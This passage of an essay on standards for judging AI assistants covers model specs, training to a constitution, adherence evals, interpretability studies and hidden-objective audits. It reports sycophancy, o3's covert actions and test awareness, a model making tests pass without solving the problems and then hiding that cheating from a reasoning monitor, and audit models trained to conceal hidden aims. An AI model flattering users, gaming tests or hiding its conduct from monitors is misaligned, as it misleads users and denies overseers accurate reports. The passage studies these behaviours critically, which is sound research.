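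Avoiding sycophancy is a default. OpenAI lets users change the model's tone implicitly, so a chatty message may get a chatty reply, but they have to ask explicitly for a departure from truthfulness or objectivity. The woman's evident hope for good news therefore didn't justify false praise. Under the spec, the assistant should be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy and go against the user's interest.

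OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This commitment concerns the company's aims, so nobody can check it by reading replies alone. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also has a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which is meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

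Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the January 2026 edition replaced a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, with long explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. He also reports that the text first came to light in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Claude had evidently absorbed much of the text, but a model that can recite a rule may still not follow it.

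Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the assistant the company wants to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. It asks Claude not to be sycophantic and rules out even white lies. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but when someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about their having other support too.

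Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much to leave to the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* concedes that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes. Elsewhere it prefers explanations, because a rigid rule can go wrong in a situation that its writers didn't foresee. OpenAI argues against relying on clever models with few rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make and people can't debate a boundary nobody has written down. Crosby would presumably have sided with OpenAI, since two inspectors can agree more easily on the width of a blade than on whether a reply showed care for someone's long-term interests.

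### Training a model to a text

Publishing a specification doesn't change a model's behaviour, so developers have had to find ways to train models on one. Anthropic's researchers described an early method, constitutional AI, in a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. It worked like this:

1. The researchers gave harmful requests to a model that they had trained only to be helpful, and it often complied.
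2. They showed the model its own answer together with a written principle, and asked it to criticise the answer and then rewrite it. They repeated this with other principles.
3. They fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.
4. They had the new model write two answers to each of many requests, and asked a model which answer fitted a principle better.
5. They trained a reward model on those choices and used its scores in reinforcement learning.

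The written principles replaced human raters only on questions of harm. Raters' choices still determined what counted as helpful, and a flattering appraisal of a business plan looks more like a helpful answer than a harmful one. A company could therefore train a model on a constitution and still have the model's flattery depend on the raters' choices. Anthropic has since widened the constitution's role, and Claude now uses it to produce training material, including sample conversations, suitable replies and rankings of possible replies.

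OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, makes the model reason about the rules. Melody Guan and colleagues presented it in 2024 and applied it to safety policies. They gave a model a request with the relevant part of the policy and had it reason through the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the best. They then removed the policy from the requests and fine-tuned a model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn to recall the rules without being given them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the grader scored new answers against the policy but was not given the reasoning, to avoid encouraging the model to write reasoning that only looked good.

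In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested deliberative alignment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. After they trained OpenAI's o3 on a short specification that forbade covert actions, its rate of them fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also contained more references to possibly being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. OpenAI says that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

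### Testing adherence

A developer can test whether a model follows its rules by writing a few sample requests for each rule, collecting the model's replies, and having a person or another model grade them against the rule. OpenAI released a set of such tests in March 2026 to measure how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI says that its models have improved broadly over time, but that a small part of the apparent gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

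The set covers as many of the spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, so it can easily miss an occasional fault. If a model gives false praise in one in ten appraisals and the developer tests five, the chance of seeing no false praise is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. OpenAI runs separate tests for sycophancy, which can use many more examples.

Outside researchers have tried to check the companies' claims. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines. They used each developer's own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's guidelines as that developer's models interpret them. Many models didn't do so consistently, and compliance differed by up to 20% between providers.

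Low compliance can also mean that the rules are at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as a business's effectiveness and social equity. They gave these to twelve leading models and measured how strongly each reply favoured one value or the other. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers suspected that models disagree where their instructions conflict or don't cover the case, so they checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec. All five broke the spec on the same request 5 to 13 times as often in high-disagreement cases as in others. A shared failure among models trained by the same company is a reason to re-examine the rule. Some principles contradicted each other, and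 others were so vague that opposite replies could both be read as compliant. The three models used as graders agreed with one another only moderately.

These requests came from a process built to find conflicts, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often ordinary users run into one. But they do weaken Crosby's case in an important respect, because he wanted requirements that would let people decide whether a product conforms, and for some requests the current specifications aren't enough to decide that.

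Alan Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish a model spec should also describe how they make models follow it and report how well they succeed. Otherwise customers have to take the company's word for it, because the company writes the spec, trains the model and usually evaluates it too.

### What is an approval-trained model for?

The discussion so far has assumed that the design is what the makers intended. Another standard is selected function, the effect for which a thing was kept or copied in the past. By this standard, it is hard to call flattery a malfunction in models trained on approval. If the score used in training predicts people's approval, and if praise tended to win approval, then the model praises people now because praise won approval then. Winning approval is the function of the praise, just as pumping blood is the function of a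 heart, so the mechanism had worked perfectly when the woman clicked the thumbs-up.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* says of flattering assistants that "The system is doing what it was designed to do." That is true only if "designed" refers to the process that shaped the model rather than to what the companies wrote. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom* has the same ambiguity in its principle of fidelity, which requires a system's outputs to stay aligned with both its stated purpose and its training objectives. An assistant whose stated purpose is honest advice and whose training objective includes approval can't always satisfy both.

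One could resist the argument by describing the history differently. Perhaps training selected accurate replies, and people's approval was only the means of finding them. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program that raises the same difficulty. Its makers train it to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors gave to millions of past applicants. We could say either that its function is to measure creditworthiness or that it is to predict what an assessor would have said. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a famous version of this problem about frogs. If every small, dark, flying thing in a frog's world is a fly, nothing in the frog's history determines whether it detects flies or small, dark, flying things.

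An assistant's history is more informative than the frog's. Suppose that raters compare an accurate appraisal with a flattering one 1,000 times. They choose the accurate one 900 times, and in the other 100 cases they miss the error in the flattering one and choose it. Selection for approval explains all 1,000 rewards, while selection for accuracy explains only 900. If training went like this, the awkward description, that the assistant was selected for approval, is the better one.

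A better reply is that approval is only part of the selection history. Graders who work from a written specification may have rewarded accuracy in the same model. Companies also select among whole models, and OpenAI selected against flattery when it withdrew its update. Millikan's theory also lets a new device take its function from the intentions that produced it. The developers used approval scores in order to get helpful replies, so her own theory gives grounds for saying that the flattering model fails. The selected function of a current assistant is therefore probably mixed, and the mix depends on how its developers weighted the scores, which outsiders rarely know.

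Even if winning approval were the assistant's only selected function, performing it would not necessarily mean that the assistant works well for us. A cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest is functioning properly, but it harms the reed warbler that built the nest. Selected function is useful for prediction. It suggests that flattery will persist until developers change what training rewards, and that telling the assistant in its specification not to flatter will do little until then. Intended function is the better basis for a complaint, because the developers offered the assistant as something that would help people.

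Cappelen and Dever leave open whether an AI system's function comes from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the goals of the human and the AI taken together. They are concerned with what a system's outputs mean, and they propose choosing the option that would give us, as interpreters, the most knowledge. For an assistant, survival might mean that people keep using a version and its maker keeps it running. If so, flattery could again serve its function. But flattery would fit badly with the goals of the woman and her assistant taken together, if those include a profitable business.

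An older tradition denies that the assistant could have a purpose of its own. Aristotle held that natural things contain a source of their own characteristic changes, and artefacts don't. An acorn grows into an oak by itself. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but nothing in the wood is directed towards sleep. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this to advanced AI systems and concludes that people impose the systems' ends from outside, through design, training and deployment. On this view, the assistant can't have a deeper purpose, such as flattery, that overrides what its makers intended.

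But Fourie lists training alongside design, and accepts that people may impose different ends at different levels of a system and that these ends can conflict. The company's writers may impose the end of giving honest advice, while its training team imposes the end of winning approval. Aristotle's distinction rules out an appeal to the assistant's own nature, but it gives us no way to choose between the two teams' ends.

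### Perfect conformity to a bad specification

Crosby's example, the Pinto, is also Baker's example of faulty design. A Pinto that met every requirement for a Pinto was a quality car by Crosby's definition, even though its petrol tank could explode and burn the people inside.

Crosby's defenders can answer that the requirements should have included surviving a collision from behind. They should have, but conformance to requirements gives no standard for judging the requirements themselves. Floridi and colleagues also ask whether a specification fulfils the intention behind it. This test finds fault with the Pinto, since Ford didn't intend its cars to explode, and with a specification that requires an assistant to be warm but doesn't mention costly mistakes. It finds no fault with a bad intention carried out well. A company might want people to spend as long as possible with its assistant,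 write that into the specification, and train a model that calls every business plan thorough and well judged. The model would conform to its specification, and the specification to the company's intention. Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user sees in the thing. Such a gap exists here, since the woman wanted an appraisal, but a standard based only on the design gives no reason why the company should be the one to close it.

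Makers can also change the standard. OpenAI says that when training teaches behaviour contrary to its spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the spec so that they match. It usually aims for the spec to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of the present. Both practices are reasonable, since some rules turn out to be mistaken and a distant ideal is hard to test. But a developer that may rewrite its spec to match its system will eventually meet its own standard. Publishing each version makes this harder to do quietly. If OpenAI deleted its rule against sycophancy, anyone could compare the two versions and object, but they would need a reason from outside the spec to say that the old rule was better.

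## The view that the inner workings matter

Two assistants could tell the woman, in exactly the same words, that her lunch plan loses money. One adds packaging and delivery to the cost of the ingredients, gets £7.20 and compares that with her price of £6.50. The other has learned to warn about any plan that puts delivery on a separate page, because most such plans in its training data lost money. A week later she raises her price to £8 and asks again. The first assistant now finds a profit of 80p on each lunch, but the second repeats its warning.

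Neither her satisfaction nor a written specification would have distinguished the two assistants in the first week, because both standards judge only the replies. More tests would have caught this shortcut, but nobody can test every plan, and people bring assistants tasks that no tester imagined. An engineer who knew how each assistant got its answer could have predicted the second failure. People who hold that the inner workings matter think this case is typical. The same answer can come from sound reasoning or from a shortcut, and only sound reasoning gives us reason to trust an assistant in a new situation.

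An internal criterion can apply to a model's process, representation or objective. The process is the steps that lead to an answer, so a criterion might be whether the assistant added the costs correctly. The representation is how the model encodes its subject, such as whether anything inside it links the delivery charge to the cost of a lunch. For the objective, the criterion might be whether the model is working towards a true appraisal or a thumbs-up. A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and researchers have studied them with quite different experiments.

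### Marking the working

An assistant that left out the 60p for packaging would put the cost of a lunch at £6.60 and still conclude, correctly, that the plan loses money. It would get full marks under outcome supervision, a training method that scores only the conclusion, but would lose marks for the error under process supervision, which scores each step.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school arithmetic problems. Both produced about the same share of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But to get reliably correct steps, the researchers needed either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14% in the best earlier work. A year later Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about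 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to harder, competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct one for about 78% of the problems, against about 72% for a reward model trained on final answers, so feedback on steps also improved the final answers on these harder problems.

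The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried process supervision and given it up for R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It is hard to define a single step outside tidy mathematics, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A model in training also learns to exploit whatever grades the steps. DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers instead. Other companies publish less about their methods, but rewards for results that a program can check are now common.

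Developers can still read a model's reasoning without training on it, and Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 why they might want to do so. Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to do this. A second model that read the reasoning caught much of the cheating. When the researchers heavily penalized such passages, the model went on cheating but mentioned it much less in its reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful as evidence. OpenAI's deliberative alignment hides the reasoning from the grader for a similar reason. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

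The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, cite a case in which Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated a total in the nineties, while another part calculated the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the carry-the-one method taught in schools, so grading its explanation would not have assessed the method it had used.

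### Two ways to add

Researchers who study representation often use tasks so small that they can hope to understand the whole network. A popular one is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this on a dial with 59 numbers. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around a circle, but the researchers concluded that the networks used it in different ways.

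The researchers argued that some networks used the clock algorithm, which turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. Others used what the researchers called the pizza algorithm, which takes the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 2 add up to 2, and so do 6 and 8. The first pair's midpoint lies towards the 1 and the second pair's towards the 7, so both are on the line joining 1 and 7. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find that line, or in practice the thin slice around it.

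The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. It can't distinguish the sums of pairs of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that opposites on one are not opposites on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every sum right. The formula for the pizza algorithm explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

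This looks like a clean case of equal output from different internals, but the account had a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked what one layer of the pizza network did by running every possible input through it, without explaining how the layer did it. Then *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clock and pizza networks differ in detail but carry out the same abstract procedure. It is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. (If a number below 12 leaves 1 on division by 3 and 2 on division by 4, it must be 10.)

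In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, studying whole groups of neurons instead of single ones. In the layer where the two algorithms should have diverged, the activity of the supposed clock network formed the same flat disc as that of the pizza network. The researchers concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Activity formed a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, in only one type of network, which received the two numbers side by side instead of blended together.

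Whether two networks use "the same" method depends partly on how much detail the description includes, so some of this dispute is about description. Still, researchers needed more than two years and several papers to understand this much about tiny networks that do simple arithmetic. Anyone who judges an assistant by its inner workings relies on interpretations of a vastly larger system, and some of those interpretations will be wrong.

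### A skull drawn twice

Kumar and colleagues give a more vivid example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the software produced a new generation of altered offspring. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that took the position of a dot and returned its colour. One line of descent ended in a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to draw that skull, using the standard method, gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

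In networks this small, researchers can draw what each neuron contributes as a separate picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's layers are full of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only at the end. When the researchers changed one connection at a time, a change in the bred network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changes in the trained network just distorted the picture.

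Kumar and colleagues call the second condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because knowledge that should be unified (here, what half a skull looks like) is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another. They compare it to badly written software with the same logic copied into many files. They hypothesize that standard training tends to produce this condition, possibly in large language models too. The orderly network came from visitors choosing pictures they liked, which is surprising given the worries about approval. Kumar and colleagues attribute this order largely to the absence of a fixed target, since symmetry had arisen in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did.

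One could object that the trained network already gets every dot right and will never receive a new input, so a better representation would improve nothing. This objection holds for a system with a fixed and fully tested job, such as a table of tide times. Kumar and colleagues answer that structure affects what a system can learn or produce next. Their answer applies to assistants, because developers retrain them repeatedly and people use them for tasks that the training data cover thinly.

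The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three, as if its way of adding depended on the objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that its way of adding may have become unified, or that it may simply have seen more examples while its way of adding stayed fractured. Both are possible, so correct answers cannot count against the hypothesis. Only evidence from inside large models could settle the question, and so far that evidence is patchy.

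*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can give the same results for all the ordinary data and still give different results for an intervention, in which someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. The woman made this kind of change when she raised her price.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict how the planets move before they could explain why. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

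Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's force predictions were poor, and software that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

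The same study covered the board game Othello. Models that almost always suggested legal moves often got the board wrong when the researchers trained them to reproduce it, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The models had retained little beyond what they needed to predict the next move. Models that better reflected the board's structure also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. This fairly directly supports the claim that inner structure matters in new situations.

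Vafa and colleagues got these results without examining the models' internals. They gave a model a few examples of a new task and observed how it filled in the rest, since a model with the right structure should do so in a way that fits that structure. Researchers can therefore test inner structure from behaviour alone, as long as the task is new to the model.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the cause of the failure was partly technical. The original model had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. They used plain numbers instead and added some noise during training to stop small errors from growing. They then varied how many past positions the model could use and examined it with linear probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's internal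 activity to see whether they can read a given quantity from it.

With 100 past positions, the probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The model with the short memory had learned something like Newton's method, and the one with the long memory something like Kepler's. But the Keplerian model predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than working from the last two.

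Here the less lawlike Keplerian model predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for real understanding. They suspect that only the Newtonian model would cope with scenarios far outside its training data, though they didn't test this and call it speculation. Representing an orbit as an ellipse is also sound, and the Keplerian model is the better choice for predicting where Mars will be next month, but sending a spacecraft there requires knowing the forces. Geach's question about "good" therefore applies to representations as well, since we have to know what a representation is for before we can call it good.

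### Looking for a hidden aim

Even a model with sound reasoning and accurate representations might be pursuing the wrong objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could detect this by running a blind audit, in which teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Auditing one model isn't enough to establish which methods work in general, so researchers have since built a larger test.

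In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to the user, promoting itself or being secretly loyal to a country. They taught half of the models the behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to admit it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could chat with each model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

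The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which did not use the suspect model's internal activity, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied text openings, had the suspect model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator all the results. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. They helped on the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but hardly at all on several others. One that pushed the model's activity toward honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

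The investigator reliably found flattery by chatting, because flattery appears in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find: chat alone revealed it in only 17 of 64 runs, while summaries of longer, probing conversations revealed it in 41. A company that tests for sycophancy with single questions may therefore detect flattery but miss deference.

At present, the best way to learn what is wrong inside a model is often to ask it many questions. That may change, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up good evidence that their investigator ignored, failed to separate from noise or failed to interpret. A more capable investigator might get more out of those tools. AuditBench also tests for behaviours, which are not quite the same as objectives. Finding that a model flatters doesn't show whether training left it with a habit of praise or whether it works out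 what will win approval and does that.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, doubts that there are settled answers inside a model to find. She argues that a model's outputs depend on the prompt, the user and the surroundings, and that evaluators should study the interaction instead of the isolated machine. AuditBench partly supports her, since several of its behaviours appear only in particular contexts. But a tendency that appears only in certain contexts is still a fact about the model, just as the car with the fuel-soaked plug is faulty even while it sits in the garage.

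### Penalising flattery from the inside

If researchers can read sycophancy from a model's internal activity, they can also try to train against it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with the reward model. They fitted a linear probe to about 400 examples that they had labelled as sycophantic or not. Their first examples would have taught the probe to object to all agreement, so they added others in which agreeing with a user who was right counted as fine. They then subtracted the probe's reading from the reward:

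new reward = old reward − λ × sycophancy score

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reply that praises the lunch plan has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 3, and the reply that points out the missing costs has 1.6 and −1. The old reward favours praise. With λ at 0.2, the new rewards are 1.4 and 1.8, and the honest reply wins.

To test the method, Papadatos and Freedman had a language model comment on poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. Another model judged which comments were more positive, and comments counted as more sycophantic the more they followed the user's opinion. The researchers generated up to 32 comments each time and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the winners more sycophantic under a reward model called UltraRM, but less sycophantic once the penalty was in place.

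Surprisingly, choosing by the scores of a second reward model, Starling, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling escaped the bias because it learned from another AI model's preferences rather than directly from people's, though they add that this other model was itself rather sycophantic. Starling may instead have been too small to learn to favour flattery. Either way, a reward model built from preferences doesn't necessarily favour flattery.

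Choosing among 32 comments is a much weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning. In training, a model might learn to flatter in ways that the probe misses, as Baker's model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Papadatos and Freedman's probe reads the reward model's activity rather than the assistant's, so the assistant couldn't evade it just by changing its own internals. But the assistant could still learn to produce replies that the probe misjudged. A developer who wanted both the benefit of the penalty and a reliable measurement would need a second probe that wasn't used in training.

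### Does good performance guarantee good structure?

All this would matter less if good performance guaranteed good structure, because developers could then focus on performance. Two theorems seem to provide a similar guarantee.

The older one comes from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A greenhouse controller that sets the heating according to the weather can serve as an example. Conant and Ashby call a controller good if it makes the result, here the temperature inside, as predictable as possible. If in cold weather it sometimes chose a setting that gives 20 degrees and sometimes one that gives 25, sticking to one of the two would make the temperature more predictable. So the best controllers never mix settings with different results in the same weather, and the simplest of the best use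 a single setting for each kind of weather. This is the whole theorem, and a controller counts as a "model" only in this sense.

A card on the wall that lists three kinds of weather with a setting for each would qualify. The theorem also assumes that the controller's choice can depend on the full state of the system, which ignores the difficulty of finding out what that state is. And it defines "good" as steady, so a controller that killed the tomatoes by holding the greenhouse at exactly 50 degrees would count as perfect.

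Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something much stronger about agents that can pursue many goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. They assume the following:

- the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the rules don't change over time;
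- the agent always has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other;
- for every goal made up of at most *n* stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

It then follows that someone who only puts goals to the agent and observes its choices can recover a world model. The method resembles offering bets on a biased coin. Ask the agent to choose between "at most 30 heads in 100 tosses" and "more than 30", then change the number until its choice flips. The number at which it flips shows how biased the agent's behaviour implies the coin to be. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

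√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a 50% probability and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when goals have up to 11 stages, 7 points with 101 stages and 2 points with 1,001. So agents that can carry out long plans must have accurate models, except of rare events. With 101 stages, the error for an event that happens 1% of the time can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could ignore the event.

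But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can do so perfectly without its choices revealing anything useful about how the world works. An agent needs a world model when it has to look ahead.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit experiments, because the two use "world model" in different senses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers still use the term loosely. In the sense that Richens and colleagues use, anything that predicts the next state well enough counts as a world model, including Kepler's ellipses. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent contains the law of gravity. It also doesn't show that the information is well organized, since even the patchwork network contains complete information about its skull.

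The theorem's assumptions also fit an assistant badly. An assistant that appraises a business plan can't see the woman's kitchen, her savings or the price of petrol, and the world it advises on is neither finite nor unchanging. The result is better evidence about what highly capable agents must contain than about whether a given assistant is sound. It shows that such agents must know what leads to what, but it doesn't cover which goals they have, because those are supplied from outside. For example, an agent that could reliably win people's approval over long conversations would need a good model of people.

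### A perfectly coherent flatterer

Suppose an assistant correctly calculates that the woman would lose 70p on every lunch. It also correctly predicts that she is hoping for encouragement and is more likely to click the thumbs-up if she gets it. Its objective is to get the click, so it praises the plan. Each step follows from the one before, its representations of the accounts and of the woman are accurate, and its objective is single and stable. It does better on any test of internal coherence than a well-meaning assistant that makes arithmetic mistakes.

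We can still say the assistant has the wrong objective, but nothing inside it makes the objective wrong. A defender of internal criteria could compare the objective it pursues with the one its makers intended, as auditors do when they look for hidden aims. The standard then comes from the design, so a company that intended its assistant to pursue clicks would have nothing to correct. The defender could instead compare the objective with what the woman needs, but that standard also comes from outside the assistant.

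Knowing how a system works inside still helps people repair it. More training in accounting might fix an assistant that had overlooked the delivery costs, but it would not fix the coherent flatterer, which had already done the calculation.

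## The view that the role and the user's interests set the standard

The woman's accountant relies on a role norm when he insists that anyone appraising a plan must check the sums. A role norm is a standard attached to a social role, regardless of what the client likes. He could also object that the flattering reply harms her real interests. Neither objection depends on whether she likes the reply or whether the company intended it.

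People who take this view still care about ratings and specifications, but they judge both by the assistant's role and the user's interests. A thumbs-up is useful if it is good evidence that the assistant helped, and a specification is good if it describes what a competent and honest adviser would do. This explains why the woman's opinion after three months of trading is better evidence than her opinion after one minute, and what was wrong with the requirements for the Pinto.

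### The argument against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most thorough version of the argument. Their target is what they call preferentism, a cluster of four claims:

- people act so as to satisfy their preferences, at least approximately, and a number for each outcome, its utility, can represent those preferences;
- a rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to that standard;
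- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can;
- an AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They say most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these. RLHF depends on the first whenever it infers a reward from someone's choices.

Their argument starts from the limited information in a preference, which only ranks one option above another. Of the 60 people who chose the reply praising the lunch plan, some may have liked its kindness, some its brevity, and some may have believed the praise. Their clicks look identical, but those who believed it would change their minds if they learned about the delivery costs, while those who wanted a short reply might not. People form preferences from their reasons and values, so a developer who knows only the preferences can't tell what people would prefer in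 a new case.

The usual mathematical model of choice has a related weakness. It says that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two replies and β = 1, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which tend to cancel out over many choices. If a thousand customers overlook the delivery costs because those are on a later page, all their mistakes favour the same reply. The model then treats the mistakes as a real preference for praise, and more data only makes the estimate more precise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer models that allow for people's limited time and attention,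 and that give more weight to choices people made after longer thought.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a person's values always fit on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. The options aren't equally good either, because then adding £100 to one would make it better, and here it wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. They accept that a single score works well enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort.

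Preferences also change as people learn, copy their friends, and get used to wanting only what they can have. If addiction or oppression has altered what someone wants, an assistant meant to satisfy preferences needs to know whether to serve the old ones or the new ones. Expected utility theory doesn't settle this, because it requires only that preferences be consistent, and someone can consistently prefer praise to solvency.

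Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence of what people value, and that developers should aim for systems that meet norms suited to their role. They think developers partly do this already, since InstructGPT's raters were judging how well each reply followed the instructions. That is a judgement of whether something is good as a thing of its kind, which is how Geach understands "good". This seems right as a description of the raters' task, but it doesn't make raters any better at spotting errors in a reply, such as a mistake in someone's financial accounts.

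For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant norm is the ideal of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch as follows:

- it doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference in one setting holds in another;
- when a choice is hard, it helps the person to make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best;
- it gives the person's values priority over passing requests where the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating them;
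- it respects other people, so it may refuse to help with harming them.

The second and third items count against both flattering the woman and ordering her to abandon her business. She might have reasons to run it at a loss for a few months, so the assistant's job is to make sure she knows about the loss.

### Whose norms?

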